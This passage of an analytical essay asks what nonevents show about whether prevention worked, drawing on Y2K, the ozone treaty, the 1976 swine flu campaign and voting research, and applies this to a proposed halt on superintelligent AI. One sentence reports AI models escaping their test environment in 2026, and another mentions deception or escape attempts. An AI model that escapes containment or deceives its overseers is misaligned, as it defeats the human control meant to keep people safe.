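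The value of h matters just as much. With h at 0.05 and no prevention, belief falls only from 50% to about 49%. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the fact that none has caused a catastrophe is very weak evidence against fearing one. The absence of a disaster is stronger evidence against a forecast with a date. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an October 2026 report that AI companies were rehearsing for a major AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. If no such disaster has happened by October 2027, and defences have not improved much, people should trust that forecast less.

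Some sceptics argue from a longer record of predicted catastrophes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that many people expected to end civilisation but that have not. It concedes that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. The record is also harder to interpret than it looks, because people acted against several of these dangers, which puts e above zero.

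A further problem arises when the feared event would kill everyone. Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines two civilisations facing asteroids. One looks for asteroids and deflects them. The other does nothing and thinks its policy is working as long as no asteroid hits. If one does hit, nobody is left to see that the policy failed. Any living observer would see an unbroken record of survival, so neglect can never look like a mistake to the people who practise it. Philosophers dispute how far to discount such a record, but it deserves less trust than a record of surviving dangers that would have left witnesses.

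Sceptics have a stronger case about cyberattacks, because those would leave witnesses. Mint's *Fears of AI-induced armageddon are overdone* recalls that in 1998 seven hackers told a US Senate committee that any one of them could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes, and that in 2012 the defence secretary warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbour". Neither disaster came. Lawson cites a 1996 RAND study in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. The two countries have now been at war, and cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. These failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts of cyber disaster, but a poor guide to a technology that does not exist yet.

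### Whether the measure worked

A government will also want to know whether its policy deserves credit for the quiet. Suppose a measure is equally likely to work completely or do nothing, and the danger has only a 10% chance of being real. Suppose also that a real danger would have an 80% chance of breaking the quiet if nothing stopped it. Quiet is certain if the measure works, and has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 92%, if it does nothing. Observing quiet therefore raises the probability that the measure works only from 50% to about 52%.

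If everyone had known that the danger was real, the same nonevent would have raised belief in the defences to about 83%. A government can learn much about its defences from a nonevent only if it already has good reason to believe the danger is real.

People are often unsure both whether the danger is real and whether the measure works. If each has even odds, the four combinations start out equally likely. When nothing happens, only the combination of a real danger and a useless measure becomes less likely, falling from 25% to about 6%. The other three rise to about 31% each, so the quiet cannot settle the dispute between the preventers and the city fathers.

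### Why the win is never final

A preventive measure has to work every year. Suppose a ban on dangerous AI has a 2% chance of failing each year. The chance that it lasts 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 45%. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is about 87%. To keep the 30-year risk down to 10%, the yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.35%.

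These figures assume that the risk stays the same and that one year's result does not affect the next. For AI the risk would probably rise as algorithms improved, unless the members kept tightening the limits.

A long period without a failure is weaker evidence of a low yearly risk than one might hope. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has had no complications yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends taking about 3/n as the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, after n cases without the event. At that rate, n cases would pass without the event only about 5% of the time. If each year of a ban counts as one case, a failure rate of 5% a year would still be plausible after 60 years without a failure, and it would take about 150 such years to bring the limit down to 2%.

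The rule gives an upper limit, and a best estimate also requires some prior belief about the rate. Treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely, in an attempt to stay neutral, gives about 3.1% after 30 quiet years. Another standard "neutral" choice gives about 1.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such choices can give conflicting advice and recommends using whatever relevant knowledge one has. Engineers have no single method either. According to Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, Raymond Freeman found 13 ways to estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

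Over many years, quiet under a strong ban slowly becomes evidence against the danger. If the calculation with e = 0.95 applied to ten separate periods in a row, belief in the danger would fall from 50% to about 40%. Belief would fall only because the ban is imperfect, and if the danger were real, there would have been about a one in three chance of catastrophe during those ten periods. A perfect ban would keep people safe, but they would never learn whether they had needed it.

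### Whether delay counts

A ban that eventually fails may still have been worth having, because it gives everyone alive some extra years, and people can use those years to make the technology safe. Suppose that each year safety researchers have a 3% chance of solving the problem and the ban has a 2% chance of failing. The solution then comes first about 60% of the time. If the ban also hampered safety research and cut the yearly chance of a solution to 1%, the solution would come first only about a third of the time. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people can still do while it lasts.

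Some delays only look like success. Before the year 2000, many organisations outside the United States dealt with a date fault in their computers by setting the clocks back. On 1 January 2000 those computers still had the fault, but they looked no different from repaired ones.

### Y2K and the countries that did less

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the usual example of a disputed nonevent. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and hospitals would fail at the same time. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, and only minor faults occurred when the date changed.

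The effort was expensive. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put the American cost at about $100 billion and cited a worldwide estimate of $500 billion. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives a total of about $300 billion. British organisations spent about £20 billion over three years, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*

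One way to judge the Y2K spending is to look at places that spent less. The economist John Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Western governments advised against travel to such countries and withdrew some embassy staff, but nothing serious happened there. Small firms that fixed things only after they broke also came through well.

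Quiggin thinks people could have known this in advance. Many systems had to handle dates in 2000 well before the year began, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to come during 1999 and most of the rest in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, even though some organisations were badly prepared. If 2000 was going to bring about twice as many failures as 1999, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This is the calculation with a large h and a small e, where quiet is informative. But 1999 was also quiet partly because big organisations had already done much of their repair work, which weakens the inference.

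Defenders of the Y2K effort answer that it is unfair to compare countries that did little with countries that did a lot, because the first group benefited from the second group's work. Software companies sent their corrections all over the world. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that the cost of repairing a line of business code fell from one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Early starters had also learned which equipment was at risk, so latecomers could skip most of the tests.

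Quiggin replies that official advice had called for checking huge numbers of individual devices, which the Americans could not have done for Italy. He also asks why Australia didn't rely on others too, if that was enough.

The Cooperation Center's own figures do not settle the matter. Its spending index, adjusted for how many automated systems each country had, runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Falling repair costs could explain a large part of that 159-fold difference, though hardly all of it, and no one has shown that Bulgaria did the same work for less.

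Reports of damage were unreliable as well. Organisations had no reason to publicise faults they had fixed. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed" and kept quiet, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

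Evidence from before 1 January 2000 is more useful. In surveys that Quiggin quotes, over 70% of American companies had already had Y2K faults, almost all of them unnoticed by the public, so faults were common and usually easy to fix. Tests in late 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001% for chips built into equipment, while experts had projected 2 to 3% a year earlier. The committee still judged the spending necessary, given what people knew in 1998.

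Repairing critical systems was probably worthwhile, and much of the other work probably was not. But the evidence is thin for a project of this size. The Australian government's report on a national effort of about A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center had both promoted the work they were judging, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that the bug might never cause trouble. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. A reader who had written laboratory software in the 1990s replied that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Another remembered filling in a compliance form for a calculator program that did not use dates.

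### The ozone layer and the world avoided

When every country takes part in prevention, no comparison group is left, so researchers have to simulate one on a computer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then widely used in industry, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which 193 countries had signed by 2009, and the ozone layer did not collapse.

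*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimates what the treaty prevented, using a model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. One simulation followed actual past emissions so that it could be checked against observations. In another, called the "world avoided", production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974. This was a cautious assumption, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17% a year until then.

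In the world avoided, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone low in the tropical stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. ENN's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* describes later modelling, which found that plants and soils would also have absorbed much less carbon.

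This is far better evidence than the mere absence of a disaster. Chemists had confirmed the reactions in the laboratory and in the atmosphere. The model reproduced past ozone levels fairly well, and a simpler model with a different design gave similar results. Chlorine from the banned chemicals was also falling by 2009, as expected if the treaty was working.

The simulation still cannot show what people would have done. Newman and colleagues assumed a world in which nobody noticed the danger, so the losses they calculated measure the benefit of the early science and the treaty together. Without a treaty, some governments would probably have acted as the damage grew, long before two-thirds of the ozone was gone. They acknowledge that nobody can know how high concentrations would have risen, and they offer the simulation as a range of possible levels and their effects. They also fixed sea temperatures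 in advance, which made the simulated lower atmosphere too cold.

### Dynamic nonevents and near misses

Much prevention consists of constant small corrections. Karl Weick, a theorist of organisations, called reliability a "dynamic nonevent", meaning a stable result that people produce by continually adjusting to changes. He drew on air traffic control and NASA, according to PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary of his original paper. A day in the air looks uneventful to passengers because controllers have spent it moving aircraft away from each other.

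Anyone who can see controllers at work has much better evidence than the absence of collisions alone. Each conflict a controller resolves shows both that collisions are a real possibility and that the system can prevent them. Kind's watchful civilisation has similar evidence in its record of every asteroid it deflected, as does Arthur's town, where people had spotted a few rats in the town hall basement before the preventers arrived. A prevention system produces such evidence when it detects threats, but if it simply blocks everything, outsiders can observe only that nothing happened.

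Near misses also show how close the system came to failing. If most threats get past the first safeguard and only the last one stops them, a clean record is a matter of luck. Hospitals have tried to use this kind of evidence. *The measurement and monitoring of safety*, by Charles Vincent and colleagues, proposes that hospitals assess how safely they are working now and what risks lie ahead, as well as past harm. *Developing and testing a framework to measure and monitor safety in healthcare* reports that when three British health organisations tried this, staff were most comfortable assessing past harm. An accident-free record makes past harm the easiest of these to assess, but it is the least informative for a catastrophe that has never happened.

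A rise in reported near misses may mean that an organisation is becoming more dangerous or that it is reporting more honestly. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes a graded response, in which an organisation first watches more closely, then tightens its rules or halts the work as it learns more.

### Which methods could work for AI

Comparing countries works for harms that stay local. If one country restricted AI tools for hacking and another did not, researchers could compare the number of successful attacks, though some of the protection would spread across borders, as it did with Y2K. A catastrophe that reaches everyone does not allow this comparison, because a failure in the lax country would also harm the strict one.

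Comparisons over time may help a little. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, pointed out that downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did in simplified tests. If such models catch up fully and no wave of serious attacks follows, that will be evidence that the caution was excessive. If attacks do follow, the delay will have given defenders time to prepare.

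Nobody can yet build an equivalent of the ozone model for AI. Newman and colleagues could rely on chemistry that others had tested, but Barrett and colleagues found no mature theory of superintelligence. A simulated AI takeover would mostly reflect the assumptions built into it about what such a system would want and how fast it would improve.

It is easier to test the defences. Under an agreement like MIRI's, the members could hide decoy computer clusters and see whether the inspectors found them. If the inspectors found all 60 of 60 decoys, the rule of three would put their chance of missing one below about 5%, and the governments would not have to wait 60 years for that result. The test would cover only tricks that the testers had thought of, and inspectors might find a real cluster without being able to stop it, but the result would be some evidence that the defences work, beyond the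 absence of disaster.

A ban would be worse at producing evidence about the danger itself. An inspector who discovers a secret training run has proved that somebody broke the rules, but not that the model was dangerous. To learn whether such systems are dangerous, people have to study some of them, which is risky. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July 2026 was informative because the company was running dangerous tests, but it also shows the risk of running them. Researchers could still examine the models that existed when a ban began, and signs of deception or escape attempts in these weaker systems would be some evidence about what stronger ones might do.

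Records opened later sometimes settle questions that inspections could not, as in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. An AI agreement could require developers to preserve their training logs, test results and internal messages when a project stops. Historians might then find out how close a project was and whether its builders had noticed warning signs. But unless someone built the system, they still could not tell whether it would have escaped control.

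## Why successful prevention loses political support

A preventive measure can lose support because it works. Even historians with every training log might be unable to tell whether the world had needed a ban on dangerous AI. Voters, who would know less, would see what they had given up and years in which nothing happened, and at each election they could vote to end the ban.

### The preparedness paradox

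People who prepare well for a danger suffer little harm from it, and afterwards they often conclude that the danger was never serious. Writers on disasters call this mistake the preparedness paradox. To estimate its size with Bayes' rule, suppose two voters both start out thinking that a danger has a 50% chance of being real. The first remembers that strong prevention was in place, while the second forgets and interprets the quiet as if there had been none. With the figures used earlier for strong prevention and for none, two consecutive quiet periods leave the first voter at 48% and the second at 4%. In the decision rule's example, 4% is too low to justify early action, so the second voter would now drop the measure even though the danger has not changed.

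Governments can abuse the idea that successful prevention makes a real danger look imaginary. If the danger had never been real, there would still have been no disaster and people would still have complained about the cost, so accusing critics of falling for this paradox doesn't show that the danger was real.

When people abandon prevention of an ordinary disease, they can recognize the mistake once the disease returns. In the mid-1970s, British doctors reported suspected brain damage in children after whooping cough vaccination. The disease had become uncommon, so parents weighed a frightening story against a benefit they could not see, and the share of children vaccinated fell from about 80% to about 30%. Epidemics followed, one with more than 100,000 cases, and vaccination eventually recovered. That recovery was possible because most children survive whooping cough, but if the fears about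 superintelligence are right, nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake.

The prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981, is different from the preparedness paradox. Suppose 1,000 people in a town each have a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other 99,000 each have a 1% risk. The small group will have 100 heart attacks and the large group 990. A change of diet that halved everyone's risk would prevent 545 of them, but 199 out of every 200 people in the large group would get no benefit. People in the town can know these figures and still feel, without being mistaken, that the diet does little for them, whereas better evidence about what a measure prevented would resolve the preparedness paradox. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten told the Guardian that people who saw hospitals coping could not understand why the shops had to shut.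 He called this the prevention paradox, but he was describing the preparedness paradox.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on whether prevention wins votes comes from American storms, floods and fires. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more, comparing each county with itself over time and adjusting for national swings.

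Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Federal spending followed a similar pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

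Healy and Malhotra list the unseen counterfactual, as in the preparedness paradox, among their possible explanations for this. Their tests suggest that part of the reason is who receives the money. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they were especially large, or when they began and ended within one presidential term, so that the president could easily take the credit. Relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes, but relief paid to state and local governments to clear debris won none, although voters can see debris being cleared. Some of the apparent indifference to prevention may therefore be a preference for direct payments. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether preparedness money paid directly to individuals would win votes, because their estimate was too imprecise.

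In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the idea that voters don't care about prevention at all. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said prevention should come before relief, and 20% said the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Hearing arguments for the other side hardly narrowed the gap. Respondents also preferred imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention. Actual ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

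Both findings could be right. Survey respondents learn what the governor did, while voters may never hear that a levee held. Gilens and colleagues add that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so officials may not advertise what they prevented. If so, publicity would help. But floods and epidemics are dangers people have already seen. Even in the sceptical groups, most people said after COVID-19 that the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like it.

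Evidence from the pandemic is mixed. Damien Bol and colleagues found that support for governing parties in Western Europe rose when lockdowns began in 2020. Dominik Schraff found in Dutch data that trust in government had been rising along with infections, and that the lockdown itself added little. This suggests people were responding more to the visible danger than to the measure against it. New Zealand is the most encouraging case for prevention. It kept the virus out while hospitals filled in other countries, and voters could see on the news every night what they had avoided. In October 2020 the governing Labour Party won half the vote. Three years later, with the danger past and prices high, it won 27%.

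### Swine flu, 1976

When nothing happens, that also affects how people judge those who made the decision. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's choice to operate on a man with heart trouble, given that 8% of patients die from the operation. Although the students had all the information the doctor had, they rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the man died than when he lived. Students in the experiments who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not. A larger repeat of the experiment in 2023 found the same bias. In the experiments with gambles, students thought better of a choice when they learned that the other option would have turned out badly, but a government that prevents a disaster can never show the public what would have happened otherwise.

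The American swine flu campaign is a classic example of a nonevent that discredited the people who had prepared for it. In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and about a dozen others fell ill. Tests found a swine virus that appeared related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford, on the advice of David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Some of the experts involved privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%.

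The campaign went badly almost from the start. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the government liable instead. Injections began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people had died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh, probably by coincidence, and several states suspended vaccination. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, which later studies put at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the campaign in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and no pandemic had come. The New York Times called the campaign a fiasco, and the incoming administration dismissed Sencer.

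The 1976 swine flu virus had stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it, and the program was not a success that people mistook for a failure. Ordering the vaccine in March was still surely reasonable, given a 10% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the new health secretary, criticized officials for combining the decisions to make the vaccine and to inject it, and for setting no point at which to reconsider. Their criticism doesn't depend on how things turned out, and officials could have stored the doses and waited to see whether the virus reappeared.

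Thirty years later, Sencer still believed that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But the people harmed by the campaign could be identified and could sue, while no one could identify the people it was meant to save. A halt on AI would also harm some people, including patients who might have had a better drug, and the people it was meant to save would be just as hard to identify.

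### Why a well-meaning politician may hold back

Prevention can fail even when voters are neither forgetful nor biased. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model of elections in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than is good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates.

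A simple example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Take 100 incumbents, 70 of them honest and 30 self-serving. Prevention is worth paying for in one term out of five. Honest incumbents want to spend only in those terms, while self-serving ones always want to, because they can steer the contracts to their friends. Each incumbent knows their own motives and whether the danger is real. Voters know neither and see only whether the incumbent spends. If all of them act on these preferences, 14 honest and 30 self-serving incumbents spend in a term on average, so a voter who sees spending should think it only 32% likely that the spender is honest. An untested challenger is 70% likely to be honest, so it makes sense to vote the spender out.

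Honest incumbents can work this out too, and those who value office hold back even when the danger is real. If half of the honest incumbents hold back, the chance that an incumbent who spends on prevention is honest falls to 19%, which gives the rest more reason to hold back. If self-serving incumbents also care more about office than about contracts, nobody spends. Incumbents then look no worse than their challengers, so voters keep them even though they know the incumbents do too little.

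In Gailmard and Patty's account, doubt about motives is enough to weaken support for prevention, even if no one doubts that the danger is real. It is less clear how much of real politics this explains. When Gilens and colleagues offered respondents corruption as a reason to prefer relief, fewer chose it than chose several of the other reasons.

Some people already doubt the motives of those who want to stop AI. Stopping it gives politicians few contracts to award, but it does give them power over an important industry, and companies that already have strong models might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in Palladium Magazine, the industrial economics analyst Ben Landau-Taylor remarks that delay makes sense for people who plan to take power themselves and need more time to do it. A halt would be easier to trust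 if the people who demanded it gained nothing from running it.

### Where support has lasted

The Dutch have paid for flood defences for decades without a disaster to remind them of the danger. After a storm flood killed 1,836 people in 1953, they built a huge system of dams and barriers, and no flood on that scale has happened since. Regional water boards, some dating from the Middle Ages, levy their own taxes and hold their own elections, and the law sets the standard that each dyke must meet. Dykes therefore don't have to compete with hospitals for money every year. Near misses also help maintain support. In 1995 the rivers rose so high that about 250,000 people had to leave their homes, but the dykes held.

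The treaty that protects the ozone layer had a good indicator, the hole over Antarctica, which satellites could map. Chemical companies soon sold cheap replacements for CFCs, so refrigerators kept working and most people never noticed that they had given anything up. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to last 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so its supporters no longer have to win a vote to renew it.

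A halt on AI could copy some of this. MIRI's draft has no end date, denies chips to nonmembers, and lets people keep the models they already have. But existing models are no substitute for what better ones might do, and a halt has no equivalent of the ozone hole for the public to watch. Inspectors who caught a secret training run could show the public the captured computer cluster, but that would be less persuasive than a satellite map of the ozone hole.

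When politicians lose interest, a Dutch dyke stays roughly as high as it was, but the draft's limits on training runs get weaker every year unless the United States and China agree to tighten them.

A halt would also require society to give up more the longer it lasted. A dyke costs much the same from one year to the next, but the gap between what AI could do and what the law allows would keep widening. In the decision rule's example, doubling the sacrifice involved in acting early raises the danger at which it is worthwhile from about 6% to about 13%. Supporters would therefore need to become more worried over time to keep thinking the halt was worthwhile, while the absence of visible harm was making them less worried.

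### What Americans say about a ban

Support for a ban is high now, before anyone has had to live under one. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, and the same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban, and it first gave respondents a short description of the technology, which could have influenced their answers.

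A year later, the pollster Data for Progress described an actual bill, the Sanders and Casar proposal, to more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in another study from that autumn opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

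Other polls suggest that support is softer than this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026 and found that Americans want to slow AI down but that very few want to stop it, because of competition with China and the hope of medical advances. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. The two kinds of result can be consistent, since a pause is temporary and a ban on superintelligence leaves today's products alone. People may support the Sanders bill because they don't expect it to take away anything they use.

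Much of the anger is also about things people can already see. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Candidates in the 2026 midterms, including the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, quickly backed pauses on data centre construction, while likely Democratic candidates for president avoided backing a pause on AI itself. A local building site is easier to oppose than a future AI system, and people who dislike data centres may have no strong view about a training limit once the building stops.

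Prevention can have economic costs before any law passes. On the Thursday after the midterms, before the new Congress had met, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and Nvidia fell 9.3%, partly because investors thought the Democrats' victory would slow AI down, as NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported.

Voters also can't count on experts to tell them that the danger is real. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. When they paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs. The two sides on extinction mostly agreed about present facts and disagreed about forecasts and causes. More evidence might settle some of these disagreements, but a halt would keep much of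 that evidence from appearing.

### Whether the coalition can win

Landau-Taylor thinks the strategy "cannot possibly work", and not only because voters are fickle. He argues that if campaigners convince the American government that AI is immensely powerful, the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with every powerful technology for a century. He thinks the movement has already made this mistake once. Its warnings about superintelligence inspired the founders of OpenAI, and its donors and contacts helped to fund DeepMind.

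He also doubts that the campaigners could hold a policy together, because they don't agree on one. Some want export controls to keep China behind while others want a treaty with China, and they disagree about whether safety tests help or give false comfort. Delay helps only if society uses the time well, and in his view American institutions are getting worse, so a later superintelligence might meet a less competent government. He takes most seriously Yudkowsky's plan to wait until people can enhance human intelligence, because it at least follows from its premises. But he thinks it would need a worldwide ban of 50 years even on wildly optimistic assumptions, and more likely a century or several, which he considers nearly impossible.

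President Trump resists a slowdown for fear of China, much as Landau-Taylor would expect. But Landau-Taylor's claim that there was no particular reason to think superintelligence was coming soon looks much less plausible now that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

LessWrong readers objected that *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* misunderstands why people want to buy time. They said most want it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates even while governments decay. One reader argued that a worried government would speed up safety more than AI, because by his figures the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, and only the first could grow many times over. Others said that there is no single movement, and that many of the policy groups the article lists want transparency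 and safety research, not a pause. These readers describe the groups fairly, but they concede the article's point that no united coalition supports a ban.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, agreed that Yudkowsky's plan was hopeless and defended merely slowing AI development. The reader argued that damaging but survivable accidents would probably come first, and that slower development would leave more time to respond to them. A slowdown is also easier to defend at elections, because the benefits still arrive, only later, and the accidents keep reminding people why they agreed to wait. But a slowdown offers much less protection if the first serious accident is not survivable.

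## The costs of acting early

Voters who turn against a ban on advanced AI may have forgotten the danger, but they may also be right that the ban sacrifices too much. The decision rule combined everything that early action sacrifices into one number, C, without breaking it down. A ban would delay whatever good AI could do and require powers that governments could abuse. It might help to start a war, and it might rest on a mistake, perhaps one made by a single government. It could also backfire by driving the work into secret or making a rival hurry, which would lower e, the chance that early action succeeds.

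### Benefits that come late or never

Bostrom, whose 2002 paper supplied much of the reasoning for prevention, also estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies (*Astronomical Waste*; Bostrom, 2003). He assumed about 10¹³ stars with room for 10 billion people around each, and calculated that every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If the future people were computer simulations, which need far fewer resources, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

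Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

That conclusion depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Someone who cares only about people already alive has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many of them will die of old age during the wait. Bostrom (2026) analyzes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure most of what kills them.

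His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everybody with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

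which holds for any x below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research continues. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let r be the rate at which research lowers that risk. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

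t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. Put roughly, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
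| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace, because rapid research makes the launch fairly safe within a few years and very slow research makes waiting pointless. Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future lengthens the delay, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life, while expecting life after the launch to be much better usually shortens it.

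In a fuller version, he separates the years before AGI exists from the period between its completion and its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after completion, because researchers can then examine the real system. So he recommends building AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is nearly the reverse of preventing transformative AI in advance. It also requires the finished system to stay under control while researchers study it, which MIRI's campaigners say no one could count on.

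The 2003 and 2026 papers show that the delay worth accepting to reduce the risk depends heavily on whose interests count. In the 2003 paper, a one-percentage-point reduction is worth 10 million years of delay. By the 2026 paper's formula, the same reduction is worth about six months when the risk is 20%.

The statistician Olle Häggström attacked the newer paper in *Full Speed Ahead!*, partly because it leaves out future generations, on whose behalf Bostrom had argued for two decades. He also thinks it is wrong about what people alive today want. He says most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. He would want the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The polls in the United States suggest that consent would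 be hard to get.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk x to stand for the share of the population that dies. The simplest model then implies that killing 96% of people is worthwhile if the remaining 4% get 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, which follows because the model adds up years of life without regard to how they are shared out.

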